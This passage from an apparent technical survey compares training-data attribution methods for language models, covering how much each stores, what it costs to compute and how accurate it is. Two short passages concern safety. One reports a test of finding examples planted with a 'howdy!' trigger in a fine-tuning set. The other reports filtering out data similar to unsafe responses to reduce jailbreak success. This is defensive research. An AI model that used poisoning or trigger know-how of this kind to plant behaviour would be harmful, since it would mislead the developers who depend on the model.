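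BM25 did worse than TrackStar on facts here, whereas it did better on C4. The subtraction hurts BM25 because the words shared by the right and wrong statements cancel out, leaving only the answer. BM25 improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

### Why small candidate sets mislead

Before TrackStar, researchers usually tested fact tracing with about 300 distractors (passages that don't state the fact) per query. Chang and colleagues repeated this test with TRAK and got a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.401, similar to the published result. When they had TRAK search all 19.6 million sentences, its MRR fell to 0.001. Training on the sentences TRAK ranked highest made the correct answers slightly less likely.

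Both results can be true. If a method ranks the correct sentence above 99.5 per cent of the others, only one or two of 300 distractors would outrank it, but about 98,000 of 19.6 million would. To keep the correct sentence in second or third place among 19.6 million, the method would have to rank it above all but about one in 13 million. A test with 300 distractors can't distinguish a method that accurate from a good but less accurate one.

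Errors from random projection probably explain little of the fall, because the largest error grows slowly with the number of candidates. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest is typically about 2.7 standard deviations among 300 candidates and 5.3 among 19.6 million. Projecting to about four times as many dimensions would offset this increase.

Chang and colleagues instead trace the failure to the lack of unit scaling and to how TRAK weights tokens. TRAK takes the gradient of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct token. This equals the gradient of log p, divided by 1 − p. A token that the model predicts with 99.9 per cent confidence normally contributes almost nothing to the gradient, but dividing by 0.001 multiplies its contribution by 1,000.

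Multiplying each token's gradient by its own (1 − p) would exactly undo the inflated weight of easily predicted tokens. TRAK instead multiplies the whole example's score by one minus the average probability. This factor ranged only from 0.6 to 1 in the test, so easily predicted tokens keep their inflated weight. Applying the correction token by token raised the MRR from 0.001 to 0.122. In the classification tasks where TRAK had worked well, each example has a single output, so the average probability is the same as the individual one.

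A low-compute method therefore needs to be tested on millions of varied candidates, including long and repetitive passages, before anyone relies on it for a whole corpus. The test can use few queries, but it still needs a gradient for every candidate. Even five million candidates may be too few to reveal rare errors, because the top ten would be two in every million, compared with three in every 100 million in C4.

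### Larger indexes since TrackStar

Nobody appears to have since published a gradient index of a larger complete pretraining corpus. Software is no longer the obstacle, because the Bergson library from Quirke and colleagues includes the first open-source implementation of TrackStar. It can either store the gradients for later queries or save disk space by scoring each training sequence against a fixed set of queries and then discarding the gradient. The *Bergson Documentation* puts the compute for TrackStar at about one to two training runs.

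Researchers who use Bergson have so far searched only samples of their corpora. *Under the Influence* sampled five million sentences from its largest corpus, which had only 5.6 billion tokens, because scoring all of it was too expensive.

The largest sample is in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (2026), in which Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues applied TrackStar to OLMo3-7B, an open model whose developer, Ai2, also released the training data. The deduplicated data contained 1.26 billion documents, too many to analyse one by one, according to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026). The team sampled 5.68 million of them, or 0.45 per cent, with about 10.5 billion tokens. For each document, they kept 256 numbers per weight matrix, or about 57,000 in total. Storing these for the whole sample would take roughly 1.3 TB.

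At that sampling rate, the search would miss any particular document more than 99% of the time. Matlin and colleagues also considered scores for individual documents too noisy to interpret, so they averaged them over 576 categories of text. To check the results, they made the model "unlearn" the 200 highest-ranked documents in each topic, then did the same with random documents on that topic and compared the damage. Unlearning the highest-ranked documents lowered accuracy on a test of social reasoning by 1.6 percentage points more than unlearning random ones. The difference was small or absent on two other tests, and on the fourth, unlearning random documents did slightly more damage.

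The whole project used about 37,000 GPU-hours on H200s or their equivalent, but this includes the unlearning runs, classifying over a billion documents and scoring six benchmarks. At the speeds in the *dattri-LLM* benchmark, a single gradient pass over the sample would take less than 600 GPU-hours.

Li and colleagues used a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters, but they indexed 3.8 million fine-tuning examples rather than a pretraining corpus. Chang and colleagues' index of C4 therefore remains the largest published test of searching a model's entire pretraining corpus.

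## Compressing the stored gradients

In one test on GPT-2 small by Li and colleagues, reading the gradient index from disk took up 96 per cent of LoGra's 211-second query time. A smaller index loads faster but gives less accurate attributions. Cutting LoGra's index from 575 GiB to 36 GiB reduced the query time to 16 seconds but more than halved the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

The Bergson library from Quirke and colleagues can score gradients without storing them, but this avoids the trade-off only for queries chosen in advance. A reusable index has to store each gradient in fewer bytes while losing as little accuracy as possible.

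### Low-rank factors

LoRIF (low-rank influence functions), the method from Li and colleagues, starts with LoGra's two-sided projection, which reduces a layer's gradient to a small matrix. It then replaces this matrix, G, with the product of two vectors:

G ≈ uvᵀ

A rank-one approximation replaces the gradient matrix G with the outer product of two vectors, u and v. If G has 384 rows and 96 columns, it contains 36,864 numbers, while u and v together contain 480. A rank-c approximation adds up c such products and stores c times as many numbers. To find u and v, the software multiplies a vector by G and its transpose in turn, eight times, which strengthens the largest component of the gradient relative to the rest.

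Comparing two compressed gradients also takes less arithmetic. The inner product of u₁v₁ᵀ and u₂v₂ᵀ equals (u₁·u₂) × (v₁·v₂), which takes about 480 multiplications for this layer instead of 36,864.

A rank-one approximation keeps some of the gradient because the tokens in a text tend to contribute similar products to the sum. It captured only 30 to 39 per cent of the squared size of the projected gradients on GPT-2 small and OLMo-3-7B, and 55 to 74 per cent on Apertus-70B, an open Swiss model. Li and colleagues don't attribute the difference to size alone, because the models also differ in design and training data.

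LoRIF compensates for this loss with a larger projection. Doubling how many numbers are kept on each side of a layer quadruples the projection dimension but only doubles the lengths of u and v. Li and colleagues found that, for the same storage, a larger projection improved accuracy more than a higher rank did.

### A truncated curvature matrix

A larger projection dimension D makes the D × D curvature matrix too big to store. LoRIF therefore keeps only the r directions in which the training gradients are largest overall. It finds them with a truncated singular value decomposition that reads the stored factors in batches, so it never holds the full table of gradients in memory.

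The Woodbury identity, a formula for inverting a simple matrix after a low-rank change, then gives the inverse without building the D × D matrix. If direction i has curvature σᵢ² and the damping is λ, the score is

score = (q·t) / λ − Σ wᵢqᵢtᵢ, where wᵢ = σᵢ² / (λ(λ + σᵢ²))

Here q and t are the query and training gradients, and qᵢ and tᵢ are their components along direction i. The first term treats every direction as if it had no curvature, and the sum corrects this for the r directions with the most curvature.

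With a damping of 1, the first term gives every direction a weight of 1. A direction with a curvature of 9 should have a weight of 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, so the correction subtracts 0.9. A direction with a curvature of 0.01 should have a weight of about 0.99, so leaving out its correction makes the weight only about 1 per cent too high. LoRIF keeps low-curvature directions in the score but gives them slightly too much weight.

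The savings for a GPT-2 feed-forward layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs are shown below, with r = 4,096 and four bytes per number for the curvature:

| Numbers kept on each side | Projected gradient | Rank-one factors | Full curvature matrix | Truncated curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 and 384 | 36,864 numbers | 480 numbers | 5.4 GB | 0.6 GB |
| 192 and 768 | 147,456 numbers | 960 numbers | 87 GB | 2.4 GB |

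In the timing test, rank-one storage alone cut LoGra's time from 211 seconds to 11, and truncating the curvature cut it to 7. However, Li and colleagues report 73 seconds elsewhere for what appears to be the same rank-one configuration with full curvature, so it is unclear how much each step contributes.

### Accuracy and storage on GPT-2

The main comparison uses 232,585 training sequences of 512 tokens and a batch of 487 queries. The second row of the table is LoRIF with truncated curvature but without low-rank factors:

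| Method | Storage | Per sequence | Query time | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, gradients recomputed | 2.1 GiB | None | 20 hours | 0.394 |
| Largest projection, uncompressed | 2,298 GiB | 10.6 MB | 1,548 s | 0.388 |
| LoRIF, rank 32 | 511 GiB | 2.4 MB | 287 s | 0.343 |
| LoGra | 575 GiB | 2.7 MB | 211 s | 0.312 |
| LoGra | 144 GiB | 663 KB | 56 s | 0.214 |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 16.6 GiB | 77 KB | 26 s | 0.207 |
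| LoRIF, rank 1, smaller projection | 4.1 GiB | 19 KB | 2.9 s | 0.139 |
| LoGra | 36 GiB | 166 KB | 16 s | 0.137 |

With enough disk space, a stored index can almost match EK-FAC, so projection itself reduces accuracy only slightly in this test. Compressing the index further reduces it much more. With the largest projection and r fixed at 4,096, replacing full projected gradients with rank-one factors reduced storage from 2,298 to 16.6 GiB and the LDS from 0.353 to 0.207.

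LoRIF's advantage over LoGra is largest when storage is limited, since it can reach about the same LDS in a ninth of the space. The rank-32 version is more accurate than LoGra but uses only 11 per cent less storage, takes longer to search, and needs six hours of preparation instead of 37 minutes.

Retraining experiments on the full dataset weakly support ranking LoRIF above LoGra. For each of ten queries, Li and colleagues removed the quarter of the training sequences that each method ranked highest, then retrained the model. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose by 13.1 with LoRIF's selection and 12.7 with LoGra's. When they removed only the top 128 sequences, the difference was too small to favour either method.

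### Results on models with 7 and 70 billion parameters

For OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B, Li and colleagues indexed 2.2 million and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. The time is for a batch of 1,000 queries, and the tail-patch score takes the place of the LDS:

| Model and method | Storage | Per example | Query time | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, LoGra | 1,639 GiB | 800 KB | 782 s | +0.55% |
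| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, small | 81 GiB | 40 KB | 36 s | +0.50% |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, large | 647 GiB | 316 KB | 470 s | +0.99% |
| Apertus-70B, LoGra | 1,815 GiB | 513 KB | 1,088 s | +0.18% |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF, small | 334 GiB | 94 KB | 223 s | +0.26% |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF, large | 1,335 GiB | 377 KB | 844 s | +0.39% |

Scores for the two models aren't comparable, because the researchers used different learning rates and trained on 8 retrieved examples for OLMo and 48 for Apertus.

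The improvement comes from storing a larger projection in fewer numbers. In the largest layers of Apertus-70B, each gradient is an 8,192 × 43,008 matrix. LoGra projects it to a 16 × 84 matrix and stores all 1,344 entries. The large version of LoRIF projects it to a 128 × 672 matrix, which has 86,016 entries, and stores that matrix as 800 numbers.

The researchers also had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judge the top result for each of the 1,000 queries. On Apertus-70B, it rated 16 per cent of LoRIF's top results as completely irrelevant, compared with 41 per cent of LoGra's. A relevant result is not necessarily an influential one, but a developer inspecting LoRIF's results would have far fewer irrelevant ones to discard.

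Compressing the stored gradients does not reduce the time needed to compute them. Building the Apertus index on two H200 processors took 180 hours with LoGra and 186 or 200 hours with LoRIF, which is 360 to 400 GPU-hours. LoRIF takes longer because it computes larger projections and fits the truncated curvature.

LoRIF recovers that extra time after enough query batches. The break-even number is the additional preparation time divided by the time saved on each batch:

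| Comparison with LoGra | Extra preparation | Saved per batch | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, large | 4 hours | 312 s | 46 batches |
| Apertus-70B, small | 6 hours | 865 s | 25 batches |
| Apertus-70B, large | 20 hours | 244 s | 295 batches |

At 1,000 queries per batch, the large Apertus index saves time overall only after about 295,000 queries, so a developer would choose it for its accuracy rather than to save time. The small index breaks even on time after 25,000 queries and takes up less than a fifth of LoGra's disk space from the start.

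Li and colleagues state that they ran large-scale tests only on fine-tuning data and have not tested accuracy at pretraining scale. To reduce resource use, they truncated examples to 1,024 tokens for OLMo and 512 for Apertus, so the index omits anything a model learned from text past those limits.

### Sparse gradients

*GraSS* reduces the arithmetic needed to compress gradients more than it reduces the space needed to store them. FactGraSS, its version for language models, selects some entries of a layer's inputs and output gradients, forms a small gradient matrix from them, and applies the sparse projection to that matrix. It can select the entries at random or learn which ones preserve plain gradient products.

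On GPT-2 small, with 4,096 numbers per layer, FactGraSS with a learned selection scored an LDS of 0.238 and took 6.3 seconds for compression, while LoGra scored 0.234 and took 22.2 seconds. Keeping a random selection of inputs and output gradients, with no further projection, did just as well, scoring 0.239 in 5.6 seconds. The paper leaves the success of this crude method largely unexplained.

FactGraSS stores every projected number, so it uses as much disk space as LoGra for the same projection dimension. Li and colleagues compared it with rank-one LoRIF at equal storage. At 16.6 GiB, FactGraSS scored at most 0.097 and LoRIF scored 0.207. At 4.1 GiB, the scores were 0.056 and 0.139, respectively.

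Developers can also combine the two methods by selecting inputs and output gradients before computing LoRIF's factors. In the 16.6 GiB version, a learned selection made projection and factorisation 1.39 times as fast with almost no change in accuracy, but in the 4.1 GiB version it lowered the LDS to 0.114. The timings exclude the forward and backward passes, so the whole job would speed up by less.

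### Fewer bits per number

Quantisation, which stores each number less precisely, can also shrink an index. *QLESS* (Ananta, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2025) applied it to LESS, a method that selects fine-tuning data by gradient similarity. LESS takes gradients for a small set of added parameters, projects them to 8,192 numbers, and repeats this at several checkpoints. For about 270,000 examples, the stored gradients took up 16.5 GB at 16 bits per number and 1.03 GB at one bit, or roughly 61 KB and 4 KB per example.

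The one-bit version keeps only each number's sign. The two-bit version can lose some of those signs because it divides the numbers by the largest absolute value and rounds the results to −1, 0 or 1, so any number smaller in size than half the largest becomes zero. If 8,192 numbers follow a normal distribution centred on zero, about 95 per cent of them become zero. Dividing by the average absolute value instead produces fewer zeros.

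Ananta and colleagues measured accuracy indirectly by fine-tuning models on the 5 per cent of examples that each version ranked highest. The results are average scores on three benchmarks:

| Model | Random 5% | 16-bit store | One-bit store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.9 | 47.8 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.7 | 66.2 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4 | 71.3 | 70.7 |

The Llama 2 result is the most informative, because selection clearly beats chance there and one-bit storage keeps all of the benefit. On Qwen2.5-7B, even 16-bit storage is less than one point better than random selection, so the test can hardly measure any loss from quantisation. Choosing a useful 5 per cent of a dataset is also easier than identifying the few examples behind one output.

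One-bit storage can badly distort influence scores in methods that use a curvature correction, which QLESS does not. Heo and colleagues measured the correlation between each method's scores on GPT-2 with 16-bit and one-bit storage. At 96 KB per example, the correlation was 0.82 for LoRIF, but 0.09 for LoGra with random projections and −0.21 for GraSS.

### One-bit projection in the EK-FAC eigenbasis

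Heo and colleagues designed their own method, eigenbasis-corrected one-bit gradient projection (EOGP), to withstand this loss of precision. For each weight matrix, it works as follows:

1. Rotate the gradient into EK-FAC's directions and keep the 262,144 with the highest curvature.
2. Divide each component by the square root of its curvature plus damping. Doing the same to the query gradient applies the full curvature correction when the two are multiplied.
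3. Use principal component analysis on a sample of 10,000 examples to find the 2,048 combinations of these components that preserve the most information.
4. Store the sign of each resulting number, plus their average size.

For instance, the numbers (3, −1, 2, −2) have an average size of 2, so the index stores their signs and the number 2, which together approximate the originals as (2, −2, 2, −2). The query stays at full precision. Heo and colleagues suggest that the division in the second step makes the numbers more similar in size, so replacing their sizes with the average introduces less error.

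The compressed gradient for each weight matrix takes 2,048 bits for the signs and two bytes for the average, or 258 bytes in total. OLMo 2 32B has 448 such matrices, so each example takes 116 KB, compared with 62 GB for the uncompressed gradient.

On GPT-2, EOGP at 96 KB per example had a higher LDS than LoGra, GraSS and LoRIF at 1,536 KB. At 384 KB, its LDS was close to that of K-FAC with uncompressed gradients, which take up 162 MB per example. This is the strongest published result for a small index, but it comes from one small model fine-tuned on a small dataset. Heo and colleagues wrote their own version of LoRIF and limited its curvature to 256 directions, whereas Li and colleagues used 2,048 to 16,384 in the GPT-2 results above.

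On the OLMo 2 models, the researchers compared each method's rankings with those from uncompressed EK-FAC rather than retraining the models. EOGP did about as well with under 16 KB per example as the other methods did with over 100 times as much storage. However, each query had only 1,000 candidates, so the result may not carry over to a corpus of millions.

Using EK-FAC as the reference could favour EOGP, which uses EK-FAC's directions. Two checks reduce this concern. On GPT-2, methods that matched EK-FAC's top 20 results more closely generally had higher LDS (rank correlation 0.95). When Heo and colleagues gave LoGra and GraSS the same EK-FAC correction on the 7-billion-parameter model, EOGP still did much better.

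EOGP also needs shared matrices for its third step. On the 32-billion-parameter model, they take up 481 GB regardless of the number of examples. That is under half a per cent of an index with a billion examples, but more than the compressed gradients take up in an index with 3.8 million. Keeping 256 numbers per weight matrix instead of 2,048 reduces the shared matrices to about 60 GB.

The gradient pass takes as much compute as before. Building the store for the 32-billion-parameter model on one B200, a newer Nvidia processor than the H200, took 0.25 seconds per example with EOGP and 0.28 with LoGra.

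### Using only the output layer

RISE shrinks the index by ignoring most of the network, which also makes the gradient pass shorter. Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, use only the output layer, which turns the model's final internal vector, h, into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The gradient of that layer at one position is

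gradient = rhᵀ

where r is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct token. The forward pass produces both r and h, so RISE needs no backward pass. By the usual count, this takes 2 operations per parameter per token instead of the 4 that LoGra needs. On OLMo-3-32B, building an index of 5,000 examples took 4 to 5 minutes with RISE and 11 with TrackStar.

RISE keeps the entries of r for the most likely tokens and the correct token, then compresses r and h with random signs, much as GraSS does. It also stores a second version in which r is converted to the model's internal representation of words, so that "cat" and "kitten" can match. An example takes 0.5 MB when each compressed vector has 256 numbers, but most of the tests used far less storage. One OLMo-3-32B index needed about 1.5 KB per example, compared with about 220 KB for TrackStar.

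The main test measured how well each method found examples containing the trigger "howdy!" that had been planted in a fine-tuning set. On OLMo-3-32B, that 1.5 KB index scored 0.988 out of 1 for its top five results, and TrackStar scored 0.379. But a method can find these examples by their wording without measuring influence.

RISE's performance also dropped sharply in a larger search. Ran and colleagues added a million web documents and switched to a model that had not been trained on the planted examples. On average, 5.9 per cent of RISE's top ten results contained the trigger, compared with 3.0 per cent for keyword search. One possible cause is that RISE scales r to length 1 at every position, which gives easily predicted tokens as much weight as surprising ones. A similar imbalance partly explains why TRAK failed on a large set of candidates.

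Ran and colleagues justify using only the output layer by measuring gradient size. In OLMo-32B, the squared gradient of the output layer was up to 27.8 times that of an average layer. But they estimate that the output layer accounts for only about 30 per cent of the total in a typical large model. RISE also leaves out the curvature correction, without which a large gradient doesn't guarantee a large influence.

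Grosse and colleagues measured influence in their 52-billion-parameter model for 50 random queries, using the 500 most influential sequences for each. On average, influence was spread evenly across the layers, and they concluded that finding all the influential sequences requires the whole network. Their scores covered only feed-forward layers, so they don't show how much the output layer would have added. But RISE ignores layers that had substantial influence in these results, including the middle ones, where the influential sequences tended to be related to the query by theme.

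Middle layers also worked best in two studies of data selection. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) added wrong labels to language tasks, removed the 30 per cent of examples with the lowest influence scores, and retrained models of up to 7 billion parameters. Middle attention layers gave the best estimates, but these were classification tasks, and an output layer that chooses between a few labels may behave differently from one that predicts words. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) used single layers of Llama 2 7B to choose fine-tuning data, and the middle layers again did best.

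The last few layers may still be enough for filtering a dataset. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) simplifies LoRIF by dropping its curvature correction and using only the last four transformer blocks, so the backward pass can stop early. It projects each layer's gradient to 32 × 32 and stores it as 64 numbers instead of 1,024. Processing 939,343 fine-tuning examples took about an hour on eight H100 processors. Training without the 20 per cent of examples most similar to unsafe responses reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22 per cent.

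Reddy and colleagues argue that gradient similarity is enough when the scores only have to rank examples for removal, but it is not nearly accurate enough for attribution. On GPT-2 small, plain products of LoGra's stored gradients had an LDS of 0.058, compared with 0.312 when Li and colleagues included the curvature.

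## Recording gradients while the model trains

Building an attribution index after training requires a gradient pass over the corpus, however small the index is. Training already runs a forward and a backward pass on every example, but it discards the individual gradients. A developer who saves them in compressed form during training avoids most of the compute needed for the later pass.

A gradient recorded at step 5,000 is computed with the weights the model had when it trained on the example, whereas EK-FAC and LoGra compute every gradient at the final checkpoint. A method that uses recorded gradients therefore has to account for how later training affected each early update.

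### Capturing gradients with hooks

Hooks like those in LogIX can also record each layer's input, a, and output gradient, g, during an ordinary training run, and project both before they leave the processor. With *dattri-LLM*, the developer wraps the existing training call in a few lines of code and leaves the training loop and optimiser unchanged. Each processor writes records for its own share of the data, and the library stores each gradient under a hash of the example's content, so the order of the data doesn't affect later look-ups.

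*Traceprop* measured the extra time in LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only small matrices added to a frozen model. Recording projected gradients and curvature statistics added 2.6 per cent to training time for a model with 1 billion parameters and 11.3 per cent for one with 6.9 billion. LogIX, in its fastest configuration, added 10.7 and 27.0 per cent. The two models used different number formats, so size alone may not explain the larger model's higher percentages. The runs on the smaller model lasted only 200 steps of eight 128-token sequences, so they are weak evidence about pretraining, where the hooks would process full-size layers.

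Gradients recorded during training take up as much disk space as an index built afterwards. At LoGra's settings for an 8-billion-parameter model, they take about 3.5 KB per token. A processor training on 4,700 tokens per second would write only 16 MB per second, but a trillion tokens would fill 3.5 petabytes. An example that appears in several epochs needs a record for each appearance.

### Why the optimiser's state matters

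The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), multiplies the gradient by a learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW instead. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter: m, of its gradients, and v, of their squares. Leaving aside a correction for the first few steps, it subtracts

learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

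where ε is a tiny constant. AdamW also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step.

An example's effect therefore depends on v at the step that used it. Suppose its gradient for two parameters is (4, 1) and √v is (8, 0.5). Dividing the gradient by √v gives (0.5, 2), so the example has four times as much effect on the second parameter as on the first, even though its gradient is four times as large for the first.

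This division has to come before random projection, as with TrackStar's second moments. The hooks can divide before projecting, or they can instead save a fixed random selection of gradient entries (a random mask), each of which still belongs to one parameter. Saving m and v in full would take 64 GB per step for an 8-billion-parameter model, at four bytes per number.

### In-Run Data Shapley

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid storing gradients by computing the scores during training. The developer chooses a target text in advance, and the software estimates how much each training example lowers the target's loss at each step. For a small SGD step, the total reduction is approximately

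learning rate × target gradient · (sum of the batch's gradients)

This is a sum with one term per example. An example therefore contributes the same amount to every subset of the others, so its Shapley value equals its term. Adding an example's terms over all the steps gives its In-Run Data Shapley score. The calculation needs one inner product each time the model trains on the example, and no retraining.

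The software can compute that inner product without forming either gradient. At one token position, the entry in row j and column i of a layer's gradient is gⱼaᵢ. Writing g′ and a′ for the target's vectors, the inner product is

Σⱼ Σᵢ (gⱼaᵢ)(g′ⱼa′ᵢ) = (Σⱼ gⱼg′ⱼ) × (Σᵢ aᵢa′ᵢ) = (g·g′) × (a·a′)

For example, if g = (1, 2), a = (3, 1), g′ = (2, 1) and a′ = (1, 0), multiplying the two full matrices entry by entry and summing the results gives 12, the same as (g · g′)(a · a′) = 4 × 3. For whole sequences, the software adds up this product over every pair of token positions. It appends the target to the training batch so that one backward pass supplies all four vectors. It then leaves the target out of the parameter update.

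Wang, Mittal and colleagues measured the speed of training GPT-2 small on one A100:

| Training method | Examples per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2 |
| First-order scores, using the shortcut | 70.5 |
| Second-order scores, using the shortcut | 34.4 |
| First-order scores, forming each gradient | 4.2 |

First-order scores add about 8 per cent to training time. Second-order scores more than double it, but they account for interactions within a batch, so near-copies of a text share credit.

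The method works well for cleaning a corpus against a known target. The researchers trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, and used the Pile's validation set as the target. About 16 per cent of the training texts had negative second-order scores. A new model trained without the texts with negative scores reached the same test loss in about 25 per cent fewer steps.

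This method can't directly explain an unexpected answer from the finished model, because the target has to be available before training starts. A developer could approximate the scores for a new target from saved checkpoints, but the choice of checkpoints can greatly affect the result. The scores also count only the immediate effect of each step, even if later training reverses it.

The original formula assumes SGD. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used retraining to estimate Shapley values for the same model and data under SGD and Adam, and found a correlation of only 0.06 between the two sets. Its version of the formula for Adam treats the optimizer's running averages from earlier steps (m and v) as fixed, and training runs at about 95 per cent of normal speed.

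### Data value embeddings

In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) record projected gradients during training and process them afterwards, from the last step to the first. Their method doesn't need a target chosen in advance.

Leaving an example out of step s shifts the parameters by the learning rate times its gradient. Every later step then changes that shift. For a single parameter with a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each step multiplies the shift by 1 − 0.1 × 2, or 0.8, so about 11 per cent remains after ten steps. With many parameters, the effect on the query's loss is approximately

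(query gradient)ᵀ × (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) × η_s × (training gradient at step s)

where T is the number of steps, η is the learning rate and H is the curvature for each step's batch. Only the query gradient depends on the query. The rest is the example's data value embedding, which the developer can compute once and store.

To compute the embeddings, the software starts at the last step with a matrix M that contains only zeros. At each step it does the following:

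1. For each example in the batch, compute the embedding η(I − M) × gradient.
2. Multiply each embedding by the transpose of the example's gradient, and add the results to M.

M represents how later training would alter an earlier shift. The method also computes the curvature from the recorded gradients, so it needs no further pass through the model.

For Pythia-410M trained on 1 per cent of the Pile, the embeddings took up 171 GB, almost the same as LoGra's index. After training, one A100 produced embeddings for 668 examples per second, whereas LoGra processed 42 because it had to recompute the gradients. This sixteenfold difference in speed does not account for the work of recording gradients during training.

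Data value embeddings can also give two copies of a passage different scores, which influence functions can't. In one test, the researchers trained GPT-2 for three epochs on Wikipedia text and used a training passage as the query. A similar passage about war history ranked above the identical one after the first epoch, but the identical passage came first after the second and third. On Pythia-410M, influence was high at the very start of training, then dropped sharply and rose gradually towards the end.

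Wang, Song and colleagues checked the scores against retraining only on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, trained with SGD. They also used the SGD formula for language models trained with Adam.

### Approximating the run from checkpoints

A developer who kept checkpoints but no gradients can still approximate this calculation. SOURCE, the method in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), divides training into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. The paper's experiments used six checkpoints.

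The repeated multiplications within a segment then reduce to a single weight for each direction. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which tests a version with eight checkpoints, gives the weight for a direction with curvature μ in a segment of Δ steps as

weight = (1 − (1 − ημ)^Δ) / μ

With a learning rate of 0.001 and 10,000 steps, a direction with a curvature of 10 gets a weight of 0.1, which equals its inverse curvature. A direction with a curvature of 0.01 gets a weight of only 9.5, although its inverse curvature is 100, because training was too short for the parameters to converge along it. The formula therefore acts like damping, with the amount set by the length of training. At zero curvature, the weight is ηΔ. TracIn, an older method, uses ηΔ as the weight for every direction, so it adds up plain gradient products over the checkpoints.

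SOURCE needs little preparation during training but a lot of computation afterwards. Scoring a whole corpus at six checkpoints would take six gradient passes and six curvature fits. If the model saw each example once, scoring it only at its own segment's checkpoint would reduce the gradient computation to about one pass.

### Differentiating through the whole run

*MAGIC* treats the whole training run as one calculation from the example weights to the query's loss, with no part held constant. Applying the chain rule from the last step back to the first gives the exact derivative of that loss with respect to each example's weight, called the metagradient.

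This calculation needs the parameters and optimiser state from every step, in reverse order. For an 8-billion-parameter model, these take up 96 GB per step at four bytes per number, so saving 100,000 steps would take 9.6 PB. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes REPLAY, an algorithm that saves a few states and reruns parts of training to recreate the others. For T steps and a chosen number k, it runs training 1 + log_k(T) times and stores on the order of k × log_k(T) states. With 100,000 steps and k = 10, it runs training six times and stores about 50 states, which take up 4.8 TB.

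In practice, each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so 64 queries would take as much compute as 190 to 320 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes a method for recovering the metagradients for many queries together.

The extra computation greatly improves accuracy in short fine-tuning runs. For Gemma-2B, MAGIC predicted the effect of removing a random 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data with an LDS of 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. The predictions were for one specific run, and the retraining kept the same data order and starting parameters, which removed the randomness that limits scores in other LDS tests. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed more of the data, up to 20 per cent, because the effects were no longer linear.

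MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and standard training often doesn't. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the method can't attribute anything to the data from those steps.

Longer runs can make the metagradient unusable. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), the calculation overflowed on a full training run of a model with only 86 million parameters. Limiting the size of the numbers prevented the overflow, but the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22. On a 152-million-parameter model, four separate 100-step stretches of training gave an LDS of 0.86 to 0.99. More compute alone would therefore not be enough to apply MAGIC to a whole pretraining run.

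### AdamW-influence and the sources of error

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts data value embeddings to AdamW in a method called AdamW-influence. It tracks how removing an example changes the parameters and AdamW's two moment estimates, m and v, together. The backward calculation takes three times as much memory and arithmetic as the SGD version. The method also needs random masks instead of projections, and on language models the researchers averaged the scores from ten masks.

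They replayed training with one example missing from one step and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects. The table shows the highest and lowest learning rates for each language model:

| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

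Deng and colleagues divide the error into three parts: a mismatch between the formula and the training procedure, the straight-line approximation, and numerical noise from rounding and hardware. The mismatch arises mainly when the formula assumes the wrong optimiser. In their digit-recognition tests, the straight-line approximation caused most of the error that remained after they corrected the optimiser, and numerical noise had little effect. The approximation gets worse at high learning rates because each step moves the parameters further. Its errors also accumulate, so scores are most reliable for examples used near the end of training.

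Wang, Song and colleagues prove that this error stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts if longer runs use suitably lower learning rates, but that limit isn't necessarily small. In one of their tests, Wang, Mittal and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 with a learning rate of 0.0003, three times the highest GPT-2 rate in the table.

### Comparing the methods by retraining

*dattri-LLM*, whose speed benchmark covered models of up to 110 billion parameters, includes a much smaller test of accuracy. Its developers continued training three language models on 512 sequences of 128 tokens, using AdamW. They then replayed training 50 times, each time without one sequence, and measured the change in loss on 64 queries. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured changes, with the time to score all 64 queries on one B200 processor:

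| Method | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 (1,137 s) | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| MAGIC | 0.833 (1,265 s) | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| SOURCE | 0.773 (846 s) | 0.275 (28,026 s) | Out of disk space |
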